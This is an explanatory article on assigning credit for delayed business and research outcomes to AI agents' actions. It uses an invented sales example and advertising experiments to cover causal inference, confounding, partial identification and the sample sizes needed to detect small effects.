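# Crediting delayed business and research outcomes to the actions of AI agents

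## What it means to credit an outcome to an action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or ordering a laboratory test. Developers can train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores how well they went, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored high. How well this works depends on identifying which actions led to the reward. This is hard even in a board game, and harder in business and research, where the outcome people care about, such as a closed sale or a funded proposal, comes months after the agent acted and other people's actions in between also affect it.

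The problem matters more if agents are to learn mainly from such outcomes, as Silver and Sutton (2025) propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI developers have nearly used up the best human-written data, and that imitating people will not make a system better than people. They also object to the usual way of rewarding language models, in which an expert judges the agent's suggestion before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment itself, such as profit, sales and exam results.

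Switching from expert ratings to measured outcomes makes credit harder to assign. An expert's rating applies to a specific suggestion, even if the rating is wrong, whereas a quarterly sales figure isn't tied to any particular action. Silver and Sutton want agents to act in continuous streams lasting months or years, where a single step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still contribute to later success. They expect researchers to revisit the methods for estimating long-run value from unfinished streams, and they suggest that an agent could learn a model of how its actions affect the world. They do not discuss how an agent would separate its own effect on sales from that of the salespeople or the market. Both men are now pursuing the idea in new ventures. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence.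 Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton co-founded, as an attempt to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. People disagree about whether agents need this kind of learning for long tasks.

### The learning loop

Consider an invented company that gives an agent 200 sales leads a month. The agent decides which leads get a tailored demonstration of the product and which get a standard follow-up. Each deal closes or fails about six months later. By then salespeople have made their calls, rivals have made their offers, and the economy has loosened or tightened the buyers' budgets. To learn from these deals the agent has to go round a loop of four steps:

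1. Act and log. The agent chooses an action for each lead according to its policy, the rule (here a trained model) that turns what it knows into a choice. It records what it knew and what it did. The sequence of observations and actions that precedes one outcome is a trajectory.
2. Wait for the outcome. The agent keeps working while it waits, so at any moment about 1,200 leads are open with no result.
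3. Assign credit. When a deal closes or fails, the agent or its developers estimate how much each action in the trajectory changed the result.
4. Change the policy. Training makes an action with positive credit more likely in similar situations, and an action with negative credit less likely.

The third step has been a named problem in AI since Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They find that researchers agree on this informal idea but measure influence in many different ways. A common measure is the advantage, A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s), where q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards, and v(s) is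 the average of q over the actions the policy might choose in that situation. A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average. A widely used family of training methods changes the probability of each action in proportion to its estimated advantage, so a mistake in the third step causes a mistake in the fourth.

Pignatelli and colleagues warn that q measures a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is easier to learn than causal influence but more likely to mislead when the environment changes. Correlation and causal influence usually agree in a simulator, because the program draws each action from its own policy and can log everything the policy took into account. They may differ in a company's sales records. For example, a manager may have overruled the agent on some leads after a phone call that nobody wrote down.

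### Two potential outcomes and one observation

Statistical notation makes the causal version of the question exact. Let Y be 1 if a deal closes and 0 if it fails. Each lead has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agent gives the tailored demonstration and Y(0) if it sends the standard follow-up. The effect of the demonstration on that lead is Y(1) − Y(0). Holland (1986) sets out this model in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, attributes it mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin, and stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. For example, a demonstration might help a great deal compared with silence but not at all compared with a good phone call. A statement that credits an action is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative action.

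With two actions and two results, there are four kinds of lead.

| Kind of lead | Y(1), with demonstration | Y(0), with standard follow-up | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes only with the demonstration | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Closes only without it | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a lead gets the demonstration and the deal closes. The demonstration may have won the deal, or the buyer may have intended to sign all along, and the company's records look the same in both cases. Measuring the demonstration's effect requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to this buyer under the other action. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same case, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fuller log of the deal does not solve the problem, because it records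 only what happened. Any estimate of the other outcome has to rely on assumptions or on other leads.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, and they largely explain why agents have learned programming more easily than selling.

One way to compare Y(1) and Y(0) is to assume that the thing under study stays the same from one trial to the next. Holland's example is a light switch. If a room lights up when someone flicks the switch and stays dark when they don't, most people will conclude that the switch controls the light. They are assuming that the response does not depend on when the trial takes place and that the first trial does not affect the second. Coding tasks come close to satisfying both assumptions by design. An engineer can restore the software to exactly the same state before trying each change, and run the same tests on both versions within minutes. Some tests pass or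 fail at random, but this is still about as close as anyone gets to seeing Y(1) and Y(0) side by side. Silver and Sutton note that coding agents have built increasingly on feedback from running their code.

Nobody can rerun a sale to see whether it would have happened without the demonstration, because the buyer cannot forget the demonstration and the market changes within months. Holland gives a similar example of a fourth-grade pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, which means there is no score for the same pupil under the standard programme over that year. Rerunning a case requires restoring its starting point, which is possible for some software outcomes but not others. An agent can rerun the tests on a new feature as often as needed, but it cannot rerun the same months without the feature to see whether the feature brought in customers.

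The other way round the problem gives up on the single case and asks about an average. The treatment effect over a group of leads is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over the group. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Estimating the two averages doesn't require seeing both potential outcomes for any one lead. The leads that get the demonstration give an estimate of one average, and the rest give an estimate of the other. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how leads end up in each group. A randomised experiment assigns them by chance, which has no connection with a buyer's budget, needs or mood. Each group is then, apart from luck, a fair sample of all the leads, so the difference in closing rates estimates the effect.

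Suppose an agent chooses which sales leads receive a demonstration, and it favours large firms. If large firms buy more often whether or not they see a demonstration, firm size is a confounder, because it influences both the agent's action and the outcome of the deal. The raw difference in closing rates between leads that received a demonstration and leads that didn't will then include selection bias, which is the part of the difference that would exist even if demonstrations had no effect.

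An average effect can also hide opposite effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, gives a table of 20 members of Zeus's family, showing who would die with a heart transplant and who would die without one. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Demonstrations could likewise win some deals and lose just as many, and an agent that decides who gets one needs to know which deals it would win and which it would lose. The agent can estimate the average effect separately for small firms and large ones, although each estimate then rests on fewer leads.

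The notation also relies on two assumptions that *Causal Inference* spells out and that sales work can easily violate. The first is that the action has only one version. In the textbook's example, Zeus might survive under one surgeon and die under another. Similarly, "a tailored demonstration" could be careful or rushed. The second assumption is that the action taken in one case does not affect the outcome in another. If only a few of the company's engineers can give demonstrations, each demonstration the agent books takes time from some other lead. Y(1) for a single lead is then undefined until someone specifies what the other leads receive.

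### Three questions inside the word "credit"

People use "credit" for several questions at once, and the answers can differ for the same deal.

Potential outcomes make precise the question of whether an action changed an outcome. Holland distinguishes this question, about the effects of an action, from questions about the causes of an effect, and argues that statistics has most to offer on the first kind. For example, an experiment can measure how a demonstration changes the chance of a sale. Asking why a particular deal closed leads to a list of causes with no natural end, such as the product, the price, the buyer's new boss, or a rival's bad week. An agent mostly doesn't need that list to choose what to do next time.

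A trajectory may contain hundreds of actions, and its success proves little about whether any one of them made a difference. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the goal. Every later move on a winning path is part of an optimal policy but contributes nothing, because any other move at that point would have worked equally well. An action's influence can also depend on what happens afterwards. Picking up a key is useful only if the agent then opens the door. Similarly, the value of a demonstration that brings out a buyer's technical objection depends on whether somebody later answers the objection.

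When companies pay commissions, they decide who deserves the reward by contract and custom, and the answer may have little to do with who caused the outcome. A salesperson can fairly earn commission on a deal that would have closed anyway, because the company promised it. An agent trained on the commission split would learn to be present when deals close, rather than to make them close. Which of several agents produced the reward is a causal question, but Pignatelli and colleagues limit their survey to a single agent and don't cover it. To change its policy sensibly, an agent needs to know what effects its actions had and which steps contributed to the outcome, but not who deserves the reward.

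### Where the difficulty comes from

Four features of outcomes like the sale make those answers hard to get. The first is confounding, which occurs because the facts that lead an agent to act often affect the outcome too. As an agent gets better at spotting promising leads and gives demonstrations only to them, its records become less useful for estimating the effect of demonstrations.

There are also few outcomes to learn from. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, is one of Silver and Sutton's main examples of learning from experience. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. At 200 leads a month, the sales agent would need more than 40,000 years to see a hundred million deals resolve. Each deal also yields only a yes or a no, which depends heavily on chance.

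The agent, the salesperson, the rival and the economy all affect the same deal, and their separate effects need not sum to their combined effect. If a deal needed both the demonstration and a discount, removing either would have lost it, so each could be credited with the whole sale.

The last difficulty is delay, which Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish from rarity. An action may produce results often and still produce them late. By the time January's deals resolve in July, the agent has made more than a thousand further decisions without knowing how the first ones went, and it may be selling a different product at a different price. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience has to wait for real results. Their example is a new drug, which needs real trials however quickly an AI system helps to design it. They count this limit among the possible safety benefits of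 their proposal, as a "natural brake" on how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

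## How confounding enters the records of what agents did

Confounding can make a harmful action look useful. Suppose 1,000 of the sales agent's leads have now closed or failed. Half were strong, meaning the buyer had a real need and money to spend, and half were weak. The agent could usually tell strong leads from weak ones by its exchanges with the buyer, and it gave a demonstration to 80% of the strong leads and 20% of the weak ones.

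Suppose also that the demonstration is a poor one that puts some buyers off. Strong leads close 30% of the time without it and 27% of the time with it. For weak leads the rates are 5% and 4%. The company's records then come out like this:

| Kind of lead | With demonstration | With standard follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 108 of 400 closed (27%) | 30 of 100 closed (30%) |
| Weak | 4 of 100 closed (4%) | 20 of 400 closed (5%) |
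| All | 112 of 500 closed (22.4%) | 50 of 500 closed (10%) |

Demonstrations lowered the closing rate among both strong and weak leads. But the agent gave most demonstrations to buyers who were likely to sign anyway, so a manager who sees only the bottom row will conclude that demonstrations more than double the closing rate.

### Separating the effect from the selection

Potential outcomes make it possible to work out how much of the 12.4-point gap comes from the choice of leads. Let A = 1 for a lead that got the demonstration and A = 0 for a lead that got the standard follow-up. A vertical bar means "among", so E[Y(0) | A = 1] is the rate at which the demonstrated leads would have closed without a demonstration. The company observes only Y(1) for the demonstrated leads and Y(0) for the rest, so the gap in its records is

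E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0].

Subtracting the unobserved rate and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

gap = (E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]).

The left-hand bracket is the effect on the treated, meaning the average effect among the cases that received the action, and the right-hand bracket is the selection bias.

The 400 strong leads and 100 weak leads that got a demonstration would have produced 120 + 5 = 125 sales without it, a rate of 25%. The effect on the treated is therefore 22.4 − 25 = −2.6 points, and the selection bias is 25 − 10 = +15 points. They add up to the 12.4-point difference in the records.

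Which effect the company needs depends on the decision it is making. To work out what it would gain by stopping the demonstrations it now gives, it needs the effect on the treated, which is −2.6 points. If it were thinking of giving demonstrations to everyone else as well, it would need the effect on the leads that have gone without, which is −1.4 points. The average effect over all 1,000 leads is −2 points. This is smaller than the effect on the treated because demonstrations do less damage to weak leads, and the agent mostly didn't give them to those leads.

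Even with ten million leads, the gap would still be 12.4 points, and the company would only be more certain of it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about using one language model to judge another's answers. If the judge favours long answers, collecting more judgements makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Companies face the same problem when they divide credit for a sale among several advertisements. According to *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), models that learn only from records of past advertising can give precise but biased estimates, whereas experiments give unbiased but noisy ones.

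Better targeting would widen the gap. If 95% of strong leads and 5% of weak ones received demonstrations, the gap would be 19.6 points, while the effect on the treated would fall to −2.9.

### Where the shared causes come from

In the example, the agent introduces the confounding through its own targeting. Advertising platforms do this on a huge scale. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook's delivery system learns during a campaign which kinds of user tend to do what the advertiser wants, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids accordingly. The people who see the ad would therefore have bought more than average even without it.

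Targeting can also bias the records downwards. If an advertiser tells Facebook to aim for clicks but wants purchases, the system may target people who click a lot and buy little. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem for developers who run several language models and use a program called a router to send each question to one of them. If the router sends the hardest questions to the largest model, that model may have the worst record even when it would do best on every question.

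Managers who overrule the agent also add confounders. One manager hears on the phone that a buyer's budget has been approved and orders a demonstration. The sale follows, and an analyst using the records would credit the demonstration with a sale that the budget caused. Another manager sends engineers only to deals that are about to collapse, so demonstrations go to leads that would mostly have failed. Advertisers sometimes do something similar. *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (2022) describes an advertiser with a sales target who sets a higher budget when she expects each dollar to achieve little. In extreme cases, an analyst would conclude that spending more reduces sales, although it increases them. If managers in one sales office do both, an analyst may not know whether the records overstate or understate the effect of demonstrations.

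Season and market conditions affect both actions and outcomes, even when nobody intends it. Buyers with money left at the end of a financial year answer more emails, so the agent has more chances to offer a demonstration, and they also sign more contracts. Advertising researchers call the online version of this activity bias. A person on holiday doesn't visit Facebook, so she misses the ad, and she doesn't shop online that week either. Her failure to buy then counts as evidence that people who miss the ad buy less. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) lists this among the main reasons exposure to online advertising is never random. Competing advertisers can have the same effect. Gordon and colleagues point out that if another company bids high to reach mothers, fewer mothers will see the first company's ad, so the people who see it will differ from those who don't, even if the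 first company targeted nobody.

Changing market conditions make it especially hard for a company to tell what an agent has added since it arrived. LinkedIn found a randomised test hard to run when it evaluated a system that sends recommendations to its sales representatives. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) instead uses difference-in-differences to compare the six months before the system arrived with the six months after. This method takes the change among representatives who got the recommendations and subtracts the change over the same period among those who did not, so a boom that lifts both groups equally cancels out. The reported lift of 59.96%, measured in a proxy that the team calls Net Ratio, therefore depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, which the data cannot fully establish.

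An agent's earlier actions on a lead also create confounders for its later ones. Suppose 60% of leads reply warmly to a personal opening email and only 30% to a generic one. Whichever email they received, 20% of warm leads sign, compared with 5% of the others. The agent offers demonstrations mainly to warm leads, so warmth is a confounder for the demonstration. To estimate the demonstration's effect, an analyst has to compare warm leads who were offered one with warm leads who weren't.

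The same comparison would hide the effect of the email, because the closing rate is 20% among warm leads and 5% among the rest, whichever email they get. Yet the personal email raises the overall rate from 9.5% to 14% by making more leads warm. Since no single adjustment works for both actions, the analyst has to take each action separately and adjust only for what was already true when the agent chose it.

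### When the record leaves out what mattered

If the company recorded which leads were strong, an analyst can remove the bias by stratification, which means comparing leads of the same strength. The difference is −3 points among strong leads and −1 point among weak ones. Weighting these by the 400 strong and 100 weak leads that got a demonstration gives −2.6 points, the true effect on the treated.

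Stratification relies on two conditions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among leads of equal strength, nothing else that influenced the choice of action also influences the sale. Logged data cannot prove this. The second, overlap, is that each kind of lead had some chance of getting each action. If the agent had given every strong lead a demonstration, there would be no strong leads without one to compare with.

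Analysts can at least check overlap, and often find that it fails for some cases. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares several adjustment methods with an experiment on a new product feature. In the non-experimental data, users with the feature and users without it differed clearly in their estimated chance of getting it. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to the range of estimated chances that included both groups. The feature's effect on users in that range may differ from its effect on all users.

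Adjusting for an imperfect record of the confounder removes only part of the bias. Suppose the company's database rates each lead as strong or weak, but the rating is right only 80% of the time, while the agent acted on each lead's true strength. Stratifying by the rating would give an estimated effect of +8.4 points, even though the true effect is negative.

If the strength of the leads isn't recorded, the estimate stays at +12.4 percentage points. The analyst could not detect the error from the data, because the records would be the same if all the leads were alike and demonstrations really did raise the closing rate from 10% to 22.4%.

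Confounding is a serious problem for agents built on language models because developers usually keep an agent's history as text. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for assigning credit to such agents' actions, Zhang (2026) proves that a text history can leave even the sign of an action's effect undetermined. In his example, a hidden state Z is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the text history is the same either way. The action always matches Z, as might happen if a manager on the phone with the buyer chooses the action, and the reward is always 1.

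The log never contains the reward that the other action would have brought. One can fill in those missing rewards in at least two ways:

| Hidden state | Action taken | Reward received | Reward for the other action, if action 1 helps | Reward for the other action, if action 1 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the world where action 1 helps, taking it instead of action 0 raises the reward by 1 when Z = 1 and makes no difference when Z = 0, so its average effect is +1/2. In the world where it harms, it makes no difference when Z = 1 and lowers the reward by 1 when Z = 0, so its average effect is −1/2. The logs are identical in the two worlds, so no algorithm can determine from them whether action 1 helps or harms.

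An overlap check on the text would also find no problem, because the agent saw the same text every time and took each action half the time. Recording Z would not be enough here. Z always determines the action, so no two cases have the same hidden state and different actions. The sales example is easier to repair, because the agent gave no demonstration to one strong lead in five, and those leads can be compared with the strong leads that got one.

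Few methods for training language-model agents address the problem. Zhang had two researchers read 42 papers on credit assignment in full, and they found a mechanism meant to cope with relevant facts missing from the agent's observations in only 10. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportion is only a rough guide. Zhang also warns against treating the scores that many of these methods use as causal. A trained model that estimates how well a task is going, or a language model that judges each step, is making a prediction. Developers have to change the action to check whether the prediction reflects its effect.

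### Bounds on an effect that the data cannot settle

An analyst who cannot estimate an effect may still be able to find a range that must contain it, an approach known as partial identification. In the log, the 500 leads that received a demonstration closed 22.4% of the time. Without one, they would have closed between 0% and 100% of the time, so the effect on them lies between −77.6 and +22.4 percentage points. This range is not much help, because without further assumptions the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

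Assumptions about the business can narrow the range of possible effects. If the sales team is confident that the agent doesn't favour worse leads, then without demonstrations, the leads that received them would have closed at least 10% of the time, the rate for the other leads. The effect therefore cannot exceed +12.4 percentage points. If experience also suggests that no large group of leads closes more than 35% of the time without a demonstration, the effect cannot be below −12.6 points.

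We still don't know whether the demonstrations helped or hurt. They helped only if the leads that got them would otherwise have closed less than 22.4% of the time, which is 12.4 points above the rate for the leads that went without. A sales team may well have evidence about that, such as closing rates for similar firms from before the company gave any demonstrations. Sensitivity analysis means working out how much hidden selection it would take to overturn a conclusion, and Frauen and colleagues suggest both techniques for logs of language-model systems.

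A learning agent can use bounds directly. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn by watching a demonstrator who sees more than they do. One test uses Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The demonstrator sees the whole screen, and hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot reach it. The learner cannot see the opponent, so shots to the centre seem to win points by themselves. Standard learning methods failed to find an effective policy from these records, and did worse with the records than without them.

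Li and colleagues replace the usual estimate of an action's value with a worst case. When the demonstrator took the action in question, their method uses the reward that followed. When the demonstrator did something else, it assumes the lowest possible reward, followed by the worst state the agent could be in next. For a single decision with rewards that cannot fall below a, the lower bound is

E[Y(1)] ≥ P(A = 1) × E[Y | A = 1] + P(A = 0) × a,

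where P stands for the share of cases. The agent then chooses the action with the highest lower bound. In Pong the resulting agent learned to track the ball and place it in the corners, and it played about as well as the demonstrator. Across twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden, it beat the standard methods every time.

This guarantees a minimum level of performance but doesn't always find the better action. In the sales example, half the leads got a demonstration and the lowest outcome is 0, so the lower bound is 0.5 × 22.4% = 11.2% for demonstrations and 0.5 × 10% = 5% for standard follow-ups. An agent that follows the rule would therefore give every lead a demonstration and close 15.5% of them. That is above the guaranteed 11.2%, but giving every lead a standard follow-up would have closed 17.5%.

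### What experiments reveal about adjustment

A company can test how well adjustment works on real business data by running an experiment and checking whether an analyst could have reached the same result from ordinary records alone. Most of the evidence comes from advertising, where companies have billions of records and can randomly choose who is allowed to see an ad.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay on the ads that appear beside search results. People who click on such an ad often already intend to buy, so clicks and purchases are correlated even if the ad has no effect. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Ads on searches for a brand name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people who type in a shop's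 name will find the shop without the ad.

In 2018, Gordon and colleagues tested a wider range of adjustment methods on 15 Facebook campaigns, covering 500 million user records. In half the campaigns, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of about three. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates. Lewis and Rao showed in 2015 that advertising explains very little of the variation in what individuals buy, so even a slight bias in who sees an ad can outweigh the ad's effect.

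The researchers also considered the objection that Facebook's own systems use more data than the study had. They simulated a missing variable strong enough to close the gap between each adjusted estimate and the experimental one. For some campaigns, this variable had to explain more than all the existing variables combined.

The largest test is *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), which uses 563 experiments on Facebook. Some of these tested several versions of a campaign, so there are 663 comparisons between a test group and a control group. Facebook assigned users to the groups at random. Whenever the campaign's ad won the auction for a place on a control-group user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, which is the ad that user would have seen without the campaign.

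In the typical experiment only 77% of the test group saw the ad, so the difference between the test and control groups understates the ad's effect on those who saw it. Dividing the difference by 0.77 gives that effect, known as the effect on the treated. To imitate a company that had run no experiment, the researchers then discarded the control group and tried to recover the same effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't.

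They had over 5,000 features to make the comparison fair, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. Among other methods, they tried propensity score matching, in which a model estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares people who saw it only with people who had a similar chance but didn't see it.

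The other was double machine learning, which uses one model to predict from a user's features whether she will see the ad and another to predict whether she will buy. The analyst then compares the two models' errors. If people who unexpectedly saw the ad also bought more often than predicted, the ad probably caused some of the purchases, because the predictions already account for the users' features.

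In the sales example, a model given that a lead is strong would predict an 80% chance of a demonstration and a 27.6% chance of a sale. Strong leads that got a demonstration received 0.2 more demonstrations than predicted, and their sale rate was 0.6 points lower than predicted. Strong leads without one received 0.8 fewer demonstrations than predicted, and their sale rate was 2.4 points higher. One extra demonstration therefore goes with a 3-point drop in the sale rate, the correct effect for strong leads. For weak leads, the same calculation gives a drop of 1 point. If the records omit strength, the models predict the same 50% chance of a demonstration and 16.2% chance of a sale for every lead, and the method gives the uncorrected estimate of +12.4 points.

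Double machine learning cannot adjust for a variable missing from the data, but it has two advantages over simpler methods when there are thousands of features. First, small errors in either prediction do little harm to the final estimate. Second, the analyst makes predictions for each part of the data with models trained on the other parts, so that chance patterns memorised in training are not mistaken for real ones.

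Gordon and colleagues report their results as lift, meaning the increase in the outcome as a percentage of what it would have been without the ad. The median lifts were as follows:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

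Double machine learning removed some of the bias. It was more accurate than the unadjusted comparison in about four cases out of five, and it removed at least half the error in more than half of all cases. But in about three quarters of cases its estimate still differed from the experimental one by more than chance could explain.

The researchers blame the data more than the models. Each time there is space for an ad, Facebook runs a new auction to decide which one the user sees. The result depends on which rivals are bidding at that moment and on predictions about the user that the system keeps updating. Advertising platforms typically don't record all of this, so the researchers had data on each user but not on the auctions. To fix this, a platform would have to save enough data about every auction to work out the ad's chances of entering it, winning it and appearing on the screen. Because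 there are billions of auctions a day, the researchers doubt that any company would find this worth the cost.

Both methods did worst on campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, and better on campaigns looking for new customers. That is discouraging for measuring the effect of a sales agent, whose main skill is finding buyers who have already shown interest. The methods also did worse when a larger share of the test group saw the ad, which left fewer people who hadn't seen it for comparison.

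A biased estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the statistically significant effects in their experiments were positive, so an advertiser using the adjusted figures would usually have been right about whether ads increase sales, but not about whether the increase was worth the price. If a campaign needs a 10% lift in purchases to pay for itself, an advertiser would continue it based on the typical estimate from double machine learning, but stop it based on the typical experimental result. An outright reversal like the one in the sales example is still possible, but only when the action does harm.

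Adjustment has sometimes done much better. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied how much people on Facebook share information because their friends did. Friends tend to have similar interests, so they often share the same things without influencing each other, and an unadjusted comparison overstated the influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographics such as age barely helped. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, giving a result statistically indistinguishable from that of a large experiment.

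The difference probably comes from what determines exposure. A person's past sharing is a good guide to what she and her friends are interested in, and no auction affects what they see. Research on advertising also supports this explanation. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ad space and so had a record of every bid and the information available to his system at the time. His adjusted estimate matched the experimental result.

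Another approach is to learn how biased but easily collected measures relate to the true effect. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) trains a model on campaigns that included an experiment. The model learns to predict the true effect from figures that every campaign has, such as the share of people who click, and then predicts the effect of campaigns that had no experiment. This works even if clicks don't cause purchases, but somebody has to run the initial experiments, and the new campaigns have to resemble the old ones.

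A sales agent's developers have one advantage over Facebook, because they can save the exact text the model had before each choice, and the text for 200 leads a month takes up very little space. This would show what the agent based its own targeting on, but not what a manager heard on the phone. Overlap would also remain a problem, because a model that always makes the same choice when given the same text never takes different actions on two leads with identical text. The developers would have to compare leads that are only similar, or choose some of the actions at random.

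## How many outcomes are needed to detect an effect

Choosing actions at random removes confounding, but luck can still hide an effect for years. Suppose the sales company had randomly picked 500 of its 1,000 leads to get the poor demonstration, which lowers the overall closing rate from 17.5% to 15.5%. The expected difference is 2 points, but one group may happen to contain more eager buyers, which typically shifts the difference by about 2.3 points either way. In about one such experiment in five, the leads who got the demonstration would close at a higher rate than those who didn't. A thousand leads are therefore too few to detect the true effect, although they are enough to make the misleading 12.4-point gap in the company's actual records look convincing.

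### Why the sample grows with the square of the noise

Let N be the number of leads in each arm of an experiment, where an arm is a group that gets one of the actions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how far individual outcomes typically fall from their average. The average of N independent outcomes has a variance of σ²/N. An experiment compares two such averages, and the luck in one adds to the luck in the other, so the difference has a variance of 2σ²/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimate. Dividing the true effect by the standard error gives the expected t-statistic:

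t = effect / (σ√(2/N)) = √(N/2) × (effect / σ).

A common convention, the two-sided 5% test, accepts a difference as real if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This happens only 5% of the time when the action has no effect. The t that an experiment actually produces varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, so an expected t of 1.96 would pass the test only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time (80% power), the expected t has to be 0.84 higher, or 2.80. Solving for N gives

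N = 2 × 2.80² × (σ / effect)² ≈ 16 × (σ / effect)².

The number of leads needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of leads. Quadrupling the leads halves the standard error, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many leads.

Suppose the company has a new follow-up rule that raises the closing rate from 17.5% to 19.5%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a yes. Here it is about 0.39, or 19 times the effect of 0.02. The experiment needs about 5,900 leads per arm. At 200 leads a month, filling both arms takes about five years, and the last deals will take another six months to close or fail.

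| Closing rate under the new rule | Leads needed per arm | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 270 | Under 3 months |
| 22.5% | 1,000 | 10 months |
| 19.5% | 5,900 | 5 years |
| 18.5% | 23,200 | 19 years |

The company could therefore detect a very large improvement within a year. A 2-point improvement would also be worthwhile, since it would bring in about 48 extra sales a year, but confirming it would take five years, and few companies would keep everything else fixed for that long.

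A company doesn't always need this much certainty. If the two rules cost the same, it could adopt whichever is ahead. With six months of leads, 600 in each arm, it would choose the better rule about four times in five, but its estimate of the gain would have a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points.

### Twenty-five experiments on millions of people

Companies with far more customers have the same difficulty when each action has a small effect. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyses 25 randomised experiments on Yahoo, in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. The median campaign reached over a million people.

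Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign using median figures from the 19 retail experiments. It costs $0.14 per person and lasts two weeks, during which the average person spends $7 with the retailer. The standard deviation of spending is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit and wants a 25% return on its advertising, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person, which brings in $0.175 of profit for each $0.14 spent.

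That is a 5% rise in sales, but it is only 0.0047 of a standard deviation. Lewis and Rao also express it as R², the share of all the variation in sales that the ads explain:

R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054.

With two million people split evenly between the arms, the expected t is 3.30, so the experiment would probably detect the effect. With 200,000 people, the expected t is 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time, even with a more lenient, one-sided test for an increase.

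Detecting the effect doesn't show whether the ads paid for themselves. To find that out, the retailer has to distinguish a rise of $0.35 from the break-even rise of $0.28. The difference of $0.07 is a fifth of the original effect, so the experiment has to be 25 times as large, which is about 36 million people by the formula above.

The actual experiments were mostly too small for such questions. Lewis and Rao count an experiment as reliable if its expected t-statistic is above 3. Ten of the 25 could reliably distinguish ads that broke even from ads that sold nothing, and only three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. To do that, the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment on account sign-ups at financial firms 1,241 times larger. The effect on sign-ups is harder to measure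 because each person either becomes a valuable long-term customer or brings in nothing. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is over 100 percentage points wide.

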